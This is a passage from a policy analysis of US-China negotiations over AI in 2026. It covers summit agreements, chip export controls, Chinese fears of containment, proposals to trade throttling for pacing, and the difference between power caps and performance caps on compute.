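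The Washington terms come from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet describes a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" and schedules the next exchange on superintelligence for November at the latest. The leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

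BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a more ambitious outcome from the Shenzhen meeting, an agreement between the leaders to establish minimum guardrails for managing AI safety. The term "minimum guardrails" could cover almost anything. The article also reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant. The talks were still a long way from a treaty that limits compute, which would need definitions as detailed as the number format in which inspectors count operations.

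All these agreements are easy to sign because neither state has to care how efficient its rival's chips are. A hotline works equally well for both sides, and a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions stays just as fair when one side's hardware improves. The hotline could still help a later agreement on compute, because each side could use it to ask about a suspicious data centre before deciding that the other had cheated.

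*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the major disagreements that remained after the two leaders met. According to BigGo Finance, Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new restrictions were one of the threats to improved relations. Trump and Xi had planned to meet once more before the end of the year, at an international summit in the United States.

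### The Chinese fear of being kept behind

Before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). This is the warning closest to an official Chinese objection. The account's posts do not bind the government, but its affiliation makes it likely that the worry is acceptable in Beijing and perhaps common there.

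A slowdown can look like containment even if it applies equally to everyone. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and both countries halve their rate of progress. The gap in capability would stay the same, but Chinese developers would need 16 months, instead of eight, to reach the level American models have today. If AI brought a decisive military advantage during that time, the United States would hold it.

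Export controls strengthen the objection. China has watched the United States cite national security to justify restrictions on Chinese technology companies, so it has reason to suspect that a safety rule would be used the same way. An equal power cap would confirm that suspicion, because the American lead could keep growing under it.

China's objection is a good reason to reject some limits but not all of them, because it is much weaker against a performance cap. Such a cap would let China reach the American level and stay there, which it is not close to doing without an agreement. China would still be exposed if the United States left the deal, but joining would not require it to accept second place.

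Given this mistrust, Thorbecke proposes a less ambitious goal. She wants the two governments to tell each other enough about what they fear from AI, and what they are doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration. She also wants the talks kept separate from economic competition, because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips." That might protect the talks from the next trade dispute, but it would also prevent the United States from offering access to better chips, the most obvious concession it could make in return for a limit.

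### Using the threat of throttling

Goldstein and Salib (2026) take the opposite approach in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both countries. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests an exchange in which Washington refrains from throttling and China agrees to slow down.

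If they are right about second place, an equal power cap and a treaty that fixed the American advantage at 2:1 would both fail. An equal performance cap could pass their test, and so could an unequal arrangement with a believable end date. The United States would be most tempted to leave the unequal arrangement as that date approached.

The threat would work by making the alternative to a deal worse for China. If, as assumed earlier, each state's chance of winning a race equals its share of the compute, China has a 25% chance with a third of the American amount. If throttling halved what China could build, its chance would fall to 14%. If we ignore the cost of a race, China would then accept a constant share of the benefits as low as 14%, instead of at least 25%.

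But China would be satisfied with a share that low only while the threat remained. If the United States lifted its restrictions and China filled its data centres with better chips, China's chances in a race would recover and it could demand new terms. If the United States kept the power to cut off supplies, China would have to trust Washington not to use it for some other purpose. A threat can therefore bring the lagging state into a deal, but it does not solve either side's commitment problem.

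The United States also needs to hold some restrictions back as a threat, because those it imposes before negotiating, and would keep whatever China did, give China no reason to agree to anything. The November curbs look more like this kind of pressure than an offer. Amodei's plan has the same difficulty, because he wants the controls to continue alongside a safety agreement. To use throttling as Goldstein and Salib suggest, the United States would have to be willing to relax some controls in exchange for a verified limit, which many supporters of the controls would oppose.

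The threat will also weaken as new Chinese factories open and China needs fewer of the foreign chips that Washington can restrict. It is probably strongest before 2030, while China has no EUV machines in production.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes the United States as choosing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of its chip controls, and expects a policy somewhere in between. A transactional approach would let the United States offer chips in exchange for a deal. Strict enforcement would preserve its hardware lead but leave it less to offer. A middle course could have the drawbacks of both if the controls were strict enough to convince China that the United States was trying to contain it, but loose enough to let China stockpile chips.

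### How much public statements reveal

Taken at face value, the public positions rule out almost every limit on compute. American officials will not give up their lead, and China, if Goldstein and Salib are right, will not accept being permanently behind. But governments have good reasons to sound less flexible than they are, because a state that admits it would accept a poor deal is likely to be offered one.

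At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, Japan's delegates held out for 70% of American battleship tonnage. American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and learned that Japan would accept 60% if it had to. The United States stood firm, and Japan accepted 60%. Anyone relying on Japan's public position would have concluded that the treaty was impossible.

Trump's statements in 2026 also did not reliably predict what he would sign. He rejected working with China on AI safety about a week after agreeing to a dialogue on it, then reached an understanding on military AI seven weeks later. His objection to global regulation probably rules out a treaty run by an international body, at least while he is president. It is weaker evidence against a bilateral deal that he could present as his own. The agreements he made required him to give up almost nothing, so they do little to show that he would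 accept a cap on American data centres.

Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. The United States tightened chip controls just before a summit at which it wanted to extend a trade truce, which suggests that it values the hardware lead more than a slightly better atmosphere at the talks. China turned away American chips that its developers wanted, which suggests that it will accept slower progress to gain independence. Both actions make a deal based on chip sales harder to reach. But neither government had been offered a limit, so these choices do not show what either would give up for one that its rival also had to obey.

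The public debate is also too general to settle the matter, because none of the officials quoted here distinguishes a power cap from a performance cap. Equal power caps would preserve the United States' threefold advantage, while equal performance caps would eliminate it. A Chinese official who rejects "a slowdown" could still accept equal performance caps, and an American official who refuses to "give up the lead" could still accept equal power caps. Their positions would be incompatible, but negotiators would know that they were arguing about how large the American advantage should be, from none to threefold.
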